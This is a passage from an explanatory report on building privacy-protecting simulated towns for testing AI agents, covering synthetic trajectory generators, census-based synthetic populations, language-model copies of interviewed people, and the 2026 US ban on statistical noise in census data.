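Against LSTM-TrajGAN, the attack was right 98.5% of the time on a set of check-ins from New York and 94.5% on GeoLife, compared with 50% for random guessing. Against exGAN, it was right 80.0% and 91.5% of the time. The attack worked about equally well using only the released trajectories, without other movement data. When the attacker knew only a quarter of the target's visits, accuracy on the New York data fell to 82% for LSTM-TrajGAN and 66% for exGAN.

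The attack does not work on generators that start from random noise. Neither model uses differential privacy, so these results are not evidence against it. The attack does show that testers cannot assume artificial trips are private just because one program fails to link them to people.

### Promising not to memorise

Guépin, Cisse and colleagues (2026) offer a middle way in *diffGHOST*. They consider the noise that differential privacy requires too damaging to trajectories, but also reject the idea that artificial data is private by nature. Their generator adds noise only where it seems to have memorised someone's trip:

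1. A VAE compresses each real trajectory into four numbers, and an algorithm sorts trajectories with similar numbers into segments.
2. A diffusion model learns to generate trajectories for each segment.
3. For each artificial trajectory, a program finds the two closest real ones in the same segment. If the closest is less than half as far away as the second closest, the program counts the artificial trajectory as memorised.
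4. If a segment produces too many memorised trajectories, the program adds noise to all of that segment's output and keeps the results within a fixed distance of their centre.

Guépin and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen segments from each of two datasets. Eighteen segments appeared to be at risk in a large dataset of invented commuters and travellers, and 51 in GeoLife. After noise was added, none failed the test. Before the noise was added, the generator reproduced the density of GeoLife better than an existing diffusion model, with an error of 0.39 compared with 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

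This guarantee is much narrower than that of differential privacy, which holds against any attack. diffGHOST passes one test for one kind of leak, and Guépin and colleagues leave membership inference to future work. They add the same kind of random noise used in differential privacy, but do not set its size by how much one person can change the result. They also use the real records to choose which segments receive noise, and nothing hides that dependence.

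The test could also miss an obvious leak. If a woman recorded the same journey to work 200 times and an artificial trip copied her route, the two real trips closest to it would be almost equally distant and both hers, so the program would not count it as memorised. GeoLife contains many trips by few people, so this could happen often. A better test would compare the distance to the closest real trip with the distance to the closest one by a different person.

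### What a tested agent would notice

Buchholz and colleagues found that the private neural generators kept the overall shape of a city but lost much of the road network. Noise is only part of the cause, since generators without a privacy guarantee also produce implausible routes. In the New York data, Cherigui and colleagues classed 32% to 61% of the trajectories from three such generators as implausible, compared with 7.5% of the real ones. TRAJRACE uses only legal turns, but in Porto and Chengdu about a quarter of the turns in its artificial trips never occur in the real ones. An agent that learned travel times from such data could expect traffic on empty roads and send ambulances on needlessly long routes. Developers can correct some of these errors by moving points onto a public road map, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

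PrivTrace, TRAJRACE and the generators that Buchholz and colleagues tested produce trips one at a time, and diffGHOST works with half-hour windows of GeoLife. These studies do not measure whether simulated people return home. If a developer strung such trips together into days, a simulated woman who left her village for the city in the morning would be no more likely than anyone else in the city to go to that village in the evening. If 2% of the people in the city centre live in her village, only about 2% of the village's commuters would return to it. Village populations could still be right on average, but different people would occupy the houses each night, so an agent planning home visits would have no stable households to plan for. The developer would have to give each resident a fixed home and use the private data only for the routes.

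Buchholz and colleagues used only locations, so their results do not show whether a private generator preserves the daily pattern of travel. The artificial trips from TRAJRACE have no clock times either, so a developer has to add departure times from elsewhere. Spreading them evenly over the day would make an agent look better than it is, because the simulation would have no rush hour. A trusted data holder can publish the citywide number of trips for each hour under differential privacy with little relative error, because these totals are large.

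The usual tests are bad at detecting when a generator has lost rare journeys. If one real trip in 10,000 goes to the dialysis clinic, a sample of 3,000 artificial trips from a perfect generator would include no such trip 74% of the time. In those cases, a generator that had lost the journey completely would look the same. Measures of the busiest cells or the most frequent patterns exclude such trips by design.

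TRAJRACE is designed to add more noise to turns near the start or end of a trip, near long stops and on roads with few exits. In Chengdu, this reduced the share of such turns that phones reported truthfully from 70% to 54%. These turns often lead into the streets where people live or to hospital entrances, and they are the ones an ambulance agent most needs to get right. TRAJRACE also cannot generate a trip of more than 30 road segments. In the Paris records that LaRock and colleagues studied, the median journey passed through 51 points of the road network, so on a map of similar detail, more than half of the real journeys would be too long for TRAJRACE to generate.

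## Building synthetic populations from census tables and interviews

To generate artificial trips, developers need synthetic people with fixed homes. They usually build these people from census tables, which cover everyone but relate only a few characteristics to each other, and from surveys and interviews, which describe far fewer people in much more detail. The tables expose hardly anyone, so realism conflicts with privacy mostly in the use of surveys and interviews.

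### Fitting a table to its totals

Iterative proportional fitting is a common way to combine census tables and interviews. It starts from a table of positive numbers and multiplies each row by whatever number gives that row the right total, then does the same for each column. Adjusting the columns usually throws the row totals off a little, so a program repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

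In the flood example, the town published only two totals: 50 old people and 50 people without cars. A developer who knows nothing else starts with a 1 in all four cells. The first step changes every 1 to 25, which makes both totals correct, so the procedure stops. The result is the faulty copy, with 25 old people without cars instead of 40.

Suppose the developer also has a survey of 15 residents that overrepresents old people and people without cars.

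| Step | Old, no car | Old, car | Younger, no car | Younger, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Correct the ages | 44.4 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Correct the cars | 36.4 | 7.1 | 13.6 | 42.9 |
| Correct the ages again | 41.8 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 37.9 |
| Correct the cars again | 38.8 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 41.1 |
| After many rounds | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The fitting recovers the real town because multiplying a whole row or column never changes the odds ratio. In the survey this is (8 × 4) / (1 × 2) = 16, and in the real town it is (40 × 40) / (10 × 10), also 16. In the uniform table it is 1, which means that age and car ownership are independent. The final table thus gets its totals from the census and its association from the starting table. (A real survey of 15 people would rarely have exactly the right odds ratio.)

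The survey is also the sensitive part. Only one old person with a car answered it. Without her, that cell would be 0 and stay 0 under multiplication, so the fitting would move towards a town where all 50 old people lack cars. Her record alone changes the agent's plan from 50 seats to 40. Differential privacy is designed to limit this kind of influence, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would obscure a count of 1.

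The old woman with a car is more exposed if the developer wants more than two characteristics for each simulated person. A simple way to get them is to copy whole survey records until the totals are right. Each of the eight old people without cars would then appear five times in the simulated town. The old woman with a car would appear ten times, along with her job, income and any illness the survey recorded.

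A larger survey would reduce each respondent's influence on the synthetic population. The link between age and car ownership could also come from a national table, which would expose nobody in the town. This would work as well as local data if old people give up driving at much the same rate everywhere, but it would mislead the agent in a hill village where people drive until they are 90.

### GenWorld's 196,608 residents

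Li and colleagues built GenWorld, a simulated version of the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima, from census tables without a sample of individual records. The tables cover 198 small areas, or tracts, 13 of them uninhabited. For each inhabited tract, the program works as follows:

1. It fits a table of age by sex to the census totals and draws residents from it.
2. It groups the residents into households so that the household sizes match the census.
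3. It picks the right number of workers among people of working age and deals out occupations at random in the right proportions.
4. It places each household in a residential building with enough room, and sends pupils to school according to the school districts.
5. It draws a workplace for each worker from plots of land that suit the occupation.

The last step uses a gravity rule. The probability that worker *i* gets a job on plot *j* is proportional to

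*A*ⱼ / *d*ᵢⱼ^β,

where *A*ⱼ is the plot's capacity for workers and *d*ᵢⱼ is its distance from the worker's home. If β is 2, the value GenWorld uses for assigning students to universities, a plot with twice the capacity is twice as likely, and one twice as far away is a quarter as likely. Some workers therefore get long commutes, as in a real city.

Li and colleagues used a language model to set the probabilities of activities for groups of residents, because querying it about every resident every 15 minutes would take about 19 million requests per simulated day. They divided people into three age groups and nine occupational groups, and days into weekdays and weekends, which gives 54 combinations. For each combination, the model repeatedly scored possible activities from 0 to 10, and the program converted the average scores into probabilities. If shopping scores 8 and two other errands score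 4 each, residents choose shopping half the time. Start times and durations come from Japan's national time-use survey.

This reduces the computation the simulation needs, but it gives a 66-year-old and a 95-year-old without jobs identical preferences. In the test runs, nobody works at weekends, so no nurses or bus drivers are on duty on Sundays. In an emergency run, a warning went out at 15:00 and all 1,000 residents were at home at 15:00. A flood-response agent tested there would never meet a resident who ignored the warning or got stuck on the way home. Li and colleagues say that the run demonstrates the software and does not predict how people would behave in an evacuation.

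The number of residents in each tract matches the census by construction, and the other totals are mostly close. To match the census exactly, on average about 6% of a tract's residents would have to change age group and about 3% would have to change household size, while almost 10% of workers would have to change occupation.

All these checks cover one characteristic at a time, so they could not detect the error in the flood example. GenWorld probably contains several errors of that kind. Li and colleagues suggest that the fitting could start from a uniform table, which would make age and sex independent. In a tract that is 52% women, about 21 of 40 people over 85 would then be women, but the real number would typically be closer to 27 because women live longer. A citywide table of age by sex would fix this without exposing anyone. Occupations are assigned at random, so a school leaver is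 as likely as a 60-year-old to hold any given job. This is harder to fix, because a table of occupation by age, sex and tract would have many cells with only one or two people.

### A check against the wrong city

Li and colleagues also compared GenWorld's commuting distances with phone records. The median commute was 5.0 kilometres for the 7,525 commuters they identified in the records and 10.1 kilometres for GenWorld's workers. In both, the longest tenth of commutes were about 19 kilometres or longer. They concluded that GenWorld has too few very short commutes and too many of 5 to 15 kilometres.

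The comparison almost certainly used people from a different city. The records come from YJMob100K, which Pintér and then Mishra and colleagues traced to Nagoya. Nagoya is almost 400 kilometres from Higashihiroshima, too far for the dataset's 100-kilometre-wide grid to cover both. Because the publishers had removed the coordinates, Li and colleagues matched the coast and hills by hand to the area around Higashihiroshima, with an estimated error of less than 500 metres.

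If so, the comparison doesn't show whether GenWorld's commuting is realistic. The mistake may also have affected the population itself, because Li and colleagues say they set β using mobility data, and YJMob100K is the only mobility dataset they list. Hiding the location seems to have misled a team that needed it for a legitimate purpose.

GenWorld does not claim to forecast traffic, evacuations or the effects of policies. It also does not check whether its stored probabilities match what the language model would answer if asked again, and it tests only one mid-sized city. As a test environment, it would suit an agent that needs a plausible number of people in each neighbourhood. It is close to ideal for privacy because its residents come from published tables. How well those tables protect people depends on what a statistics office does before publishing them, so the US ban on statistical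 noise in census data matters to developers of simulated cities.

### Combinations missing from the sample

Other developers train a generative model on a sample of real records and use it to generate new people. Unlike iterative proportional fitting, the model can produce combinations of characteristics that nobody in the sample has. But Li and colleagues note in their review of the field that such a model has trouble distinguishing sampling zeros, which are combinations that exist in the city but are missing from the sample, from structural zeros, which are combinations that are impossible or practically impossible.

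Suppose 20 of a city's 200,000 residents are over 80, live alone and still farm. A sample of 5,000 residents would include none of them about 60% of the time, and it would never include a four-year-old widow. Fitting by multiplication leaves both counts at zero, while adding a small number to every cell makes both possible. A generative model can do better by learning that many people over 80 live alone and that some farmers are over 80. But a model that readily generates combinations missing from the sample may produce 14-year-old widows as well as the old farmer, and one that rarely does so may omit the farmer. Developers can write rules to exclude widowed children, but many unrealistic combinations are merely odd, and developers won't have thought to exclude them.

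A model that seldom departs from the combinations in its sample also puts privacy at risk. If the sample includes one old farmer who lives alone, the model is likely to reproduce her, perhaps with her household, income and district. It is unclear how often population models copy people like this. But in the hospital experiments by Stadler and colleagues, the neural network generator CTGAN gave one unusual patient almost no protection, and much the same problem applies to population models.

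### Copies of 1,052 interviewed people

Census characteristics explain little of why one person obeys a flood warning and their neighbour does not. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tried to capture such differences by simulating particular people. A software interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for two hours each. It followed a sociologists' script, with topics ranging from the person's life story to their views on policing, and asked its own follow-up questions. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as that person would.

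The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, then took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. They repeated all of this two weeks later. The simulated copies matched the participants' first answers on 68.9% of the survey questions, while the participants repeated their own answers on 81.3%. The copies were therefore 85% as accurate as the participants' second attempts. On the same measure, copies based only on age, sex, race and political views scored 71%.

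These averages combine questions about facts and opinions. The copies were right about marital status 97% of the time, which is unsurprising after a two-hour interview about the person's life, but only 43% of the time about whether the person thinks most people are fair. For a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that were too similar to ones in the interview and replaced the original language model, GPT-4o, with Claude Opus 5.5.

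Behaviour matters more than opinions in most test environments, and the interviews helped less with predicting behaviour. In the economic games, copies based on interviews did not predict people's choices significantly better than copies based on demographics. The revised version reports that the copies still play these games too rationally.

In the psychology experiments, the copies reproduced the four effects found in the human participants, and neither group showed the fifth. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the sizes of the human and simulated effects, but this figure depends heavily on one experiment, whose effect was more than ten times as large as any other. In three of the other experiments, the copies reacted roughly three to nine times as strongly as the people. An agent that tested different wordings of a flood warning on such simulated residents could easily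 overestimate, by a wide margin, how well the best one would work.

### Who may question the copies

Interviews like these are hard to anonymise. The researchers replaced names with pseudonyms, but they warned participants that personal details could still get out and that future models might infer more from the transcripts than current ones can. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask to have their data removed.

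Using less of each interview reduces accuracy only a little. In a subsample of 100 people, copies given a random fifth of the transcript scored 79% on the survey, compared with 85% for copies given the full transcript. Copies based on a short list of facts from the interview scored 83%. Such a list leaves out how a person talks, but it may still identify them. One example describes an only child from a small town who has married twice and has two children living elsewhere.

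Park and colleagues originally planned two levels of access, both for academic research:

- Researchers who signed an agreement could get combined answers from groups of copies to fixed questions, such as those in the survey.
- Researchers who wanted to put their own questions to individual copies had to explain the purpose and the possible harm to participants, and apply for approval.

In both cases the copies would stay on Stanford's server, which would log the queries, and nobody outside would receive the full set of transcripts. The researchers worried that probing questions could reveal a participant's identity, or that someone could manipulate a copy into making defamatory statements in a real person's name. In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Park compares a copy to genomic data and says the copy should belong to the person it portrays.

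The 2026 revision describes more limited access. The code and combined results are public, and academics can apply for the participants' and copies' answers to the fixed questionnaires. The interviews and the copies made from them remain unreleased, and the participants consented only to academic research, so a company could not test its dispatch software on these residents. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it, so they have an interest in such copies being accurate. They say the study's data will not be used commercially.

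### Are copies worth the exposure?

The largest independent test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), gives less encouraging results. It used copies of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and choices. It compared these people's responses with those of their copies on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies.

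| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic characteristics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so the full copies were off by about a quarter of the scale on average. The hundreds of additional answers made no significant difference to this figure. They somewhat improved the correlation, which measures how well the copies tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. The copies' average answers were about as inaccurate as an average taken from ten real people.

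Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. They correlated one person's answers to many questions with the copy's answers. If nearly everyone rates kindness highly and tax fraud poorly, a copy can score well on this measure without containing any information about the individual. Peng and colleagues correlated many people's answers to one question with their copies' answers, so the score is high only if the copies reflect how people differ from each other. This measure is better when an agent has to work out which residents will refuse to leave their homes. The studies also used different material, and Park's two-hour interviews may be more informative than Peng's questionnaires.

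The copies' systematic errors would make an agent's test too easy. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they tended to show perfect knowledge where people were ignorant and to give socially desirable answers. They also represented educated and well-paid people more accurately than others. A dispatcher tested on such callers would meet too few who are confused, badly informed or hostile, and the poorest callers would be the least realistic. Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The best version tried reached a correlation of 0.232.

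If 14 ordinary characteristics are nearly as useful as 500 answers, a developer has little reason to collect the 500, which is partly good news for privacy. A developer would have more reason to collect them for a test that depends on telling individuals apart, but the copies are not yet good enough for that.

*InterviewSim* (2026) builds copies of real people from published interviews instead of confidential ones, and presents this as a way to simulate many more people. However, people in published interviews are probably more prominent and articulate than the average emergency caller, and agreeing to an interview doesn't mean agreeing to be simulated.

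Testers also have to count the people whose responses they use to check the copies. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) recommends collecting real responses in the new setting whenever possible, and including any that help choose a model in the total human data used. If testers had to survey residents again before every use, the copies would do little to protect residents' privacy.

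### Residents built from group statistics

A developer can also describe invented people to a language model and adjust their behaviour until the group as a whole matches public statistics. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, did this for the United Arab Emirates during the COVID-19 pandemic with only ten residents, one of them an Emirati citizen. For each date, a language model estimated how likely each resident was to go to work, shop, visit a park and so on, given how strict the government's rules were. The researchers averaged the ten answers and used Google's published mobility statistics to convert the averages into changes in the number of visits.

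On later dates, the simulated residents' average error across six types of place was 25.8 percentage points, compared with 32.5 for a standard statistical model. This advantage comes entirely from workplaces, where the simulated residents' error was 7.6 and the statistical model's was 70.5. Across the other five types, the simulated residents had a higher average error, 29.4 compared with 24.9. Koaik and colleagues suggest that language models are good at predicting deliberate responses to a policy but bad at predicting routine. This explanation is tentative because the test covered only ten residents and ten dates.

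The method exposes almost no one's private information, because the ten people are fictional and the mobility statistics cover large groups. But ten residents are too few to simulate a town for testing an agent, because they leave out nearly everyone unusual, such as dialysis patients.

*CityReal* is a more ambitious version of the idea, with 3,000 residents in the Tokyo area. Each has an age, household, job, salary, home, workplace and personality, drawn from a private survey. The developers then calibrate the residents' behaviour:

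1. They simulate 500 residents and compare the group's behaviour with target statistics, such as how far people travel and by what means.
2. A language model suggests a change for one group of residents, for instance that they should prefer places near home.
3. A second model rewrites this as a mild instruction to each resident in the group, and the program keeps searching for changes that improve the match.
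4. Each of the other 2,500 residents receives the instructions of the most similar calibrated one.

Calibration reduced the difference between the simulation and Japan's time-use survey from 0.066 to 0.0016, where 0 means identical. The difference in choice of transport fell from 0.058 to 0.0021. These improvements mainly show that the calibration works, since its purpose was to match such statistics. A harder test was to predict how 1,200 survey respondents rated their well-being. Simulated residents with matching profiles scored 0.43 out of 1, while a conventional program trained on real people's activities and locations scored 0.45. That difference is within the margin of error, so the simulation did about as well on this test without the respondents' movement records, although neither result was impressive.

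Calibrating groups tends to erase unusual people. *CityReal* acknowledges that it can lose rare but realistic behaviour and that averages may hide differences among minorities. This is likely because the procedure considers only changes that affect a sufficiently large group. A dialysis patient among the 2,500 would inherit the habits of a similar resident who probably needs no dialysis. Much like noise, the simulator therefore protects unusual people by leaving them out.

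*CityReal* exposes real people more than GenWorld does, but less than the interview copies do. Its targets are group statistics, and the program places homes according to population density instead of using real addresses. But the profiles come from a survey of individuals, and a profile that combines salary, household, occupation and personality could identify a respondent if the program copied it unchanged. For developers without access to the survey, *CityReal* recommends Nemotron-Personas-Japan, an open collection of artificial profiles based on public statistics. Testing the same agent with each set of residents would show how much realism the private survey adds.

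## The 2026 US ban on statistical noise in census data

Developers who simulate an American town can start from the US Census Bureau's tables and survey samples. For decades the Bureau protected small groups in this data partly by changing some of the numbers at random. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned that practice, so the Bureau now has to protect these groups by publishing less detail. Because the Bureau still collects the same kinds of records under the same confidentiality law, developers will be able to see which kind of protection removes more realism from a simulated town.

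### Swapped households and noisy counts

The Bureau began swapping household records in the 1990 census. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, gives the example of a census block with a single Asian American household. The Bureau could exchange that household's record with one from the next block that is identical except for race. The swap would make the two blocks' figures slightly wrong but leave the town's totals right, and a neighbour could not be sure whom the table described. The Bureau kept the number of swaps secret, so users could not allow for the error.

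For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy. It added random amounts, or noise, to the detailed counts, then adjusted them so that none was negative and the figures for small areas added up to those for larger ones. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, officials said they needed the new method because faster computers, voter lists and commercial databases had made it easier to re-identify people. The Bureau added no noise to the state populations, which determine how many seats each state gets in Congress.

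Noise also protected other data that a simulated city might use. Dwork's post *An American privacy emergency*, co-signed by the Bureau's former chief scientist John Abowd and five other researchers, mentions the Bureau's quarterly workforce figures, which have contained noise since 2002. OnTheMap, the Bureau's source of commuting data, has used differential privacy since 2008.

### What the order forbids

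The order, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), is also known as DAO 216-26. It ranks three kinds of protection:

- Coarsening, the preferred kind, means rounding numbers, merging groups or areas, or giving ranges.
- Suppression means leaving numbers out. The Bureau may use it only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would make a table largely useless.
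- Noise infusion means adding random values to a dataset. The Bureau may not use it in any statistical product.

The order does not override other laws, and federal law makes it a crime to publish census data that identifies a respondent. The Bureau therefore has to withhold any table it cannot protect by coarsening or suppression.

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts both swapping and synthetic data as noise, although the order names neither. According to Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, the Bureau may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers, model small areas, run simulations and help outside researchers write code for use on the real records. It may not publish synthetic records as the final protection for a dataset.

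The ban could deprive developers of a useful source of synthetic data. *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey* (Freiman, Totty and Dajani) describes a Census Bureau prototype based on the survey, which collects information from a sample of households every year on topics such as income, commuting and health insurance. The prototype preserved 90% of statistical conclusions, compared with 94% for the sample of real records that the Bureau already publishes. Developers outside the government can still generate synthetic populations from published tables, because the order binds only the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

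The ban also covers the commuting tables, but the Bureau has not yet applied it to them. The tables come from a programme that relies on unemployment-insurance records supplied by the states, and about a dozen states require noise in their agreements with the Bureau. The Bureau treats the whole programme as one product and will keep adding noise until those agreements change. After that, the smallest flows are at greatest risk of being lost from the tables. If four people commute from a village to a hospital, the Bureau may have to hide that number or merge it with the flows from other villages.

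### One small county under each method

Suppose 48 old people without cars live in a county's four villages, and a flood-response agent has to send enough vehicles to each village. The next table shows what a developer might receive. The noise is in whole numbers with ε = 1, which gives it a standard deviation of about 1.4. The noise row shows one possible outcome.

| | Ashby | Burley | Cove | Dell | County |
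|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 23 | 14 | 9 | 2 | 48 |
| Swapping | 23 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 48 |
| Noise | 24 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 49 |
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Suppression | 23 | 14 | no figure | no figure | 48 |

Rounding is the worst method for Dell because it turns the count into 0. A developer who takes that 0 literally simulates a village where nobody needs a lift, and iterative proportional fitting cannot correct a zero. Noise would also reduce Dell's count to zero or less about one time in ten, but it would usually leave some of these people in the simulation.

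With suppression, the Bureau has to hide two numbers to protect one. If it hid only Dell's, anyone could subtract the other three villages' numbers from the county total and get 2. With both Cove and Dell hidden, the developer can still work out that they have 11 such people together, which is what the Bureau would publish if it merged the two villages. The developer can divide the 11 in proportion to population, which works well if the villages are alike but badly if most old people in Dell still drive. In a real release, the same figures may appear in several tables, and Quinterno warns that hiding one can force the Bureau to hide many others.

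Suppression is the most accurate method for Ashby and Burley because it leaves their numbers unchanged. In a town with 4,000 old people without cars, none of these methods would make a noticeable difference to the agent.

The comparison also depends on the settings. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 would distort this table more than any of the alternatives. The rows differ in how much privacy they offer, because someone who knows everyone else's data can still work out the remaining person's from an exact count.

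The Bureau still permits one random method, probabilistic rounding, although not for the 2030 census. Dell's 2 would become 10 with 20% probability and 0 otherwise. The result is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 4 people, about three times that of the forbidden noise in the table. Officials distinguish rounding from noise because it leaves the underlying records intact. It also keeps every error below 10, whereas noise can occasionally be much larger than usual.

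A developer normally wants more than one characteristic per village. If the Bureau publishes age and car ownership separately for each village and combines them only for the county, the developer has to assume that the two are related in the same way in every village. A noisy table combining them for each village would contain some information about local differences, though in a place like Dell much of the table would be noise.

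### Solving coarsened tables

Dwork argues that coarsening can fail to protect anyone even when the Bureau applies it carefully. In an invented county, North Bend and South Bend each have one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau publishes only sums of two businesses at a time. With employee numbers added to Dwork's example, the totals could be:

- 28 in South Bend's two businesses
- 32 in the two breweries
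- 20 in the two publicly owned companies, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler

Added together, the second and third totals count North Bend's brewery twice and South Bend's brewery and bottler once each. South Bend's brewery and bottler together employ 28 people, so North Bend's brewery must have (32 + 20 − 28) / 2 = 12 employees. Subtraction then gives the numbers for South Bend's businesses, and a total for North Bend gives the last number.

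Noise makes an exact solution impossible, but if it changed each total by only one or two employees, a competitor could still estimate each business's size. Dwork's conclusion that coarsening cannot be repaired seems too strong, because the Bureau could prevent this calculation by leaving out the total for publicly owned companies. But it would have to check for such combinations across all its tables, and developers would lose each table it removed.

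Johnson and Bowen point out in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order restores standards close to those of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient after attacking its own data. Such attacks are most convincing for unusual people, whom coarse tables also tend to leave out.

### The case against noise

The Commerce Department says the ban preserves trust in official statistics. Kristen Eichamer, a department spokesperson, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had cast doubt on the integrity of the statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. At a statistics conference in August, Bureau officials said that noise is hard to explain to users and that how to balance accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy decision. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz,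 Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the officials supported the ban with anecdotes but no solid research. Several audience members replied that politicians may decide to put accuracy first, but that the agency's experts should choose the method.

A better argument for the ban is that users can see what coarsening and suppression have done. A developer who finds no figure for Dell knows that something is missing, but cannot tell by looking that a figure is wrong. This objection is strong against swapping at secret rates but weaker against differential privacy, because a publisher can disclose the size of the noise without endangering anyone, and a developer can then run a test with several plausible versions of each village.

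Noise can also add people who don't exist to the published counts. One commenter on Dwork's post noted that the 2020 census shows 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a village in New York State known for its Hasidic Jewish community. That count may be accurate, a mistake or the result of noise, and nobody outside the Bureau can tell which. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who published the post on his blog, agreed that noise can produce absurd results, such as a few dozen residents on Liberty Island.

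The effect is large when a table has many empty categories. Suppose 100 categories in a village's table are empty, and the publisher adds the same noise as in the county example and replaces negative numbers with zero. About 27 of those categories will appear to have people in them, with roughly 43 invented residents in total. If the village's total population has to stay correct, the invented residents will displace real ones from the larger groups. An agent tested in a simulation of this village would meet too many kinds of unusual people, including kinds that don't exist in the real village.

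Demographers had criticised the Bureau's methods long before the ban. Steven Ruggles of the University of Minnesota, a critic of the Bureau's attack on its 2010 tables, argued that the attack did not justify adding noise to all the detailed counts. He also opposed replacing the ACS sample with synthetic records, because such records reliably contain only the relationships that their makers thought to model. This is a serious problem when testing an agent for unknown weaknesses. The flood agent would fail in the same way as before if the makers had not modelled age and car ownership together.

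The ban goes beyond these criticisms, since it also ends the swapping that the Bureau used for decades before 2020. IPUMS, the data archive that Ruggles founded, and other organisations signed a letter to the Commerce Secretary from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users. They complained that the order was forcing the Bureau to rework its protections and delaying the ACS, and asked the department to resolve the problem, without endorsing any particular kind of noise.

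### Apportionment is a separate dispute

Some of the political argument about noise is over who should be counted when Congress divides House seats among the states. Noise does not affect that division, because the 2020 state totals contained none. America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, nevertheless challenged differential privacy in a lawsuit seeking new 2020 results. Judges dismissed the case in February 2026 because the group had sued too late. The group has since filed again, and its case still challenges a technique other than differential privacy. Alabama had sued earlier to stop the noise but dropped its case.

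A House spending bill would exclude immigrants who are in the country unlawfully from the population used to divide House seats among the states, according to The Census Project's *May 2026 Census Project Update* (2026). To do this, the government would need to know how many of these immigrants live in each state. Noise in published tables does not stop the Bureau from estimating that number from its own records.

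Dwork suspects that the order's real aim is to find out individuals' citizenship. She quotes the Center for Renewing America, which White House budget director Russell Vought founded, as objecting that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' status. But the law forbids the Bureau from publishing information that would reveal a person's status, with or without noise. Officials have denied that the order has political aims.

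Noise does matter for drawing voting districts within a state, which requires counts for individual blocks. The Bureau last published such counts without noise in 1980, when they covered only some areas, contained less detail on race and did not show how many people were old enough to vote. Abowd expects that most mapmakers would find coarsened data unusable.

The order could also affect which questions the Bureau asks. Jarosz and colleagues cite leaked plans for the 2030 census in which officials use the order as a reason to stop asking about race and ethnicity. If that happened, no protection method could restore the missing information, and testers would find it harder to check whether an agent serves minority neighbourhoods as well as it serves others.

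### What developers can use now

The order does not apply to data the Bureau has already published, so developers can keep using the noisy 2020 census and older ACS tables. These may remain the most detailed source on a small village for years, although they will become outdated.

In August the Census Bureau postponed the 2025 one-year ACS estimates, which normally appear in September. It later set their release for 29 October (Census Bureau, 2026). The main tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, and a simpler set covers those with at least 20,000. Quinterno notes that a fifth of North Carolina's counties are below the lower threshold. Those counties depend on the five-year estimates, which normally come out in December. On 4 December the Bureau said it was aiming to release them in January 2027 (Census Bureau, 2026).

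Those five-year estimates will combine four years of data protected under the old rules with one year under the new ones. The first set without any of the older noise will cover 2025 to 2029. Until then, a developer who sees a village's figures change between releases may have trouble telling whether the population changed or only the privacy protection. The ban also affects the ACS sample of individual records, according to a list by Abowd cited in CTData's *Differential Privacy*. This could be a greater loss for developers than coarser tables, since the sample shows which characteristics occur together within a household.

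Accounts differ on how much data will disappear. Hart reports that officials said at a session in August that they were not discontinuing any product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports, based on attendees' notes from the same session, that whole datasets would disappear. Both could be partly right, because the Bureau can keep publishing the ACS while removing many of its tables.

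A better test should be possible in 2027, when the Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census. The data will include a simulated version of the complete, unprotected census file, so outside researchers can compare the protected tables with the records behind them. A developer could build one synthetic town from the protected tables and another from the simulated records, run the same agents in both, and see whether their scores or ranking change.

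## City sensor networks as a source for simulated environments

Census tables show how many people live in a village, but they are often years out of date. A digital twin also needs current data from sensors, such as how busy the streets are this morning. Engineers can build privacy protection into the sensors so that identifying details never leave the device, but then nobody can recover those details if a tester later needs them.

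### What the sensors record

| Sensor | What it records | Use in a digital twin | Whom it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Images, from which software can extract counts, speeds and paths | Cars and pedestrians at junctions | Anyone in view |
| Traffic counter, such as a wire loop under the road | Passing vehicles, sometimes with length and speed | Traffic flows | Drivers on quiet roads |
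| Air or noise sensor | Pollution, temperature, loudness | Conditions near homes and roads | Hardly anyone |
| Wi-Fi or phone detector | Codes that nearby devices transmit | Routes and travel times | Owners of the devices |

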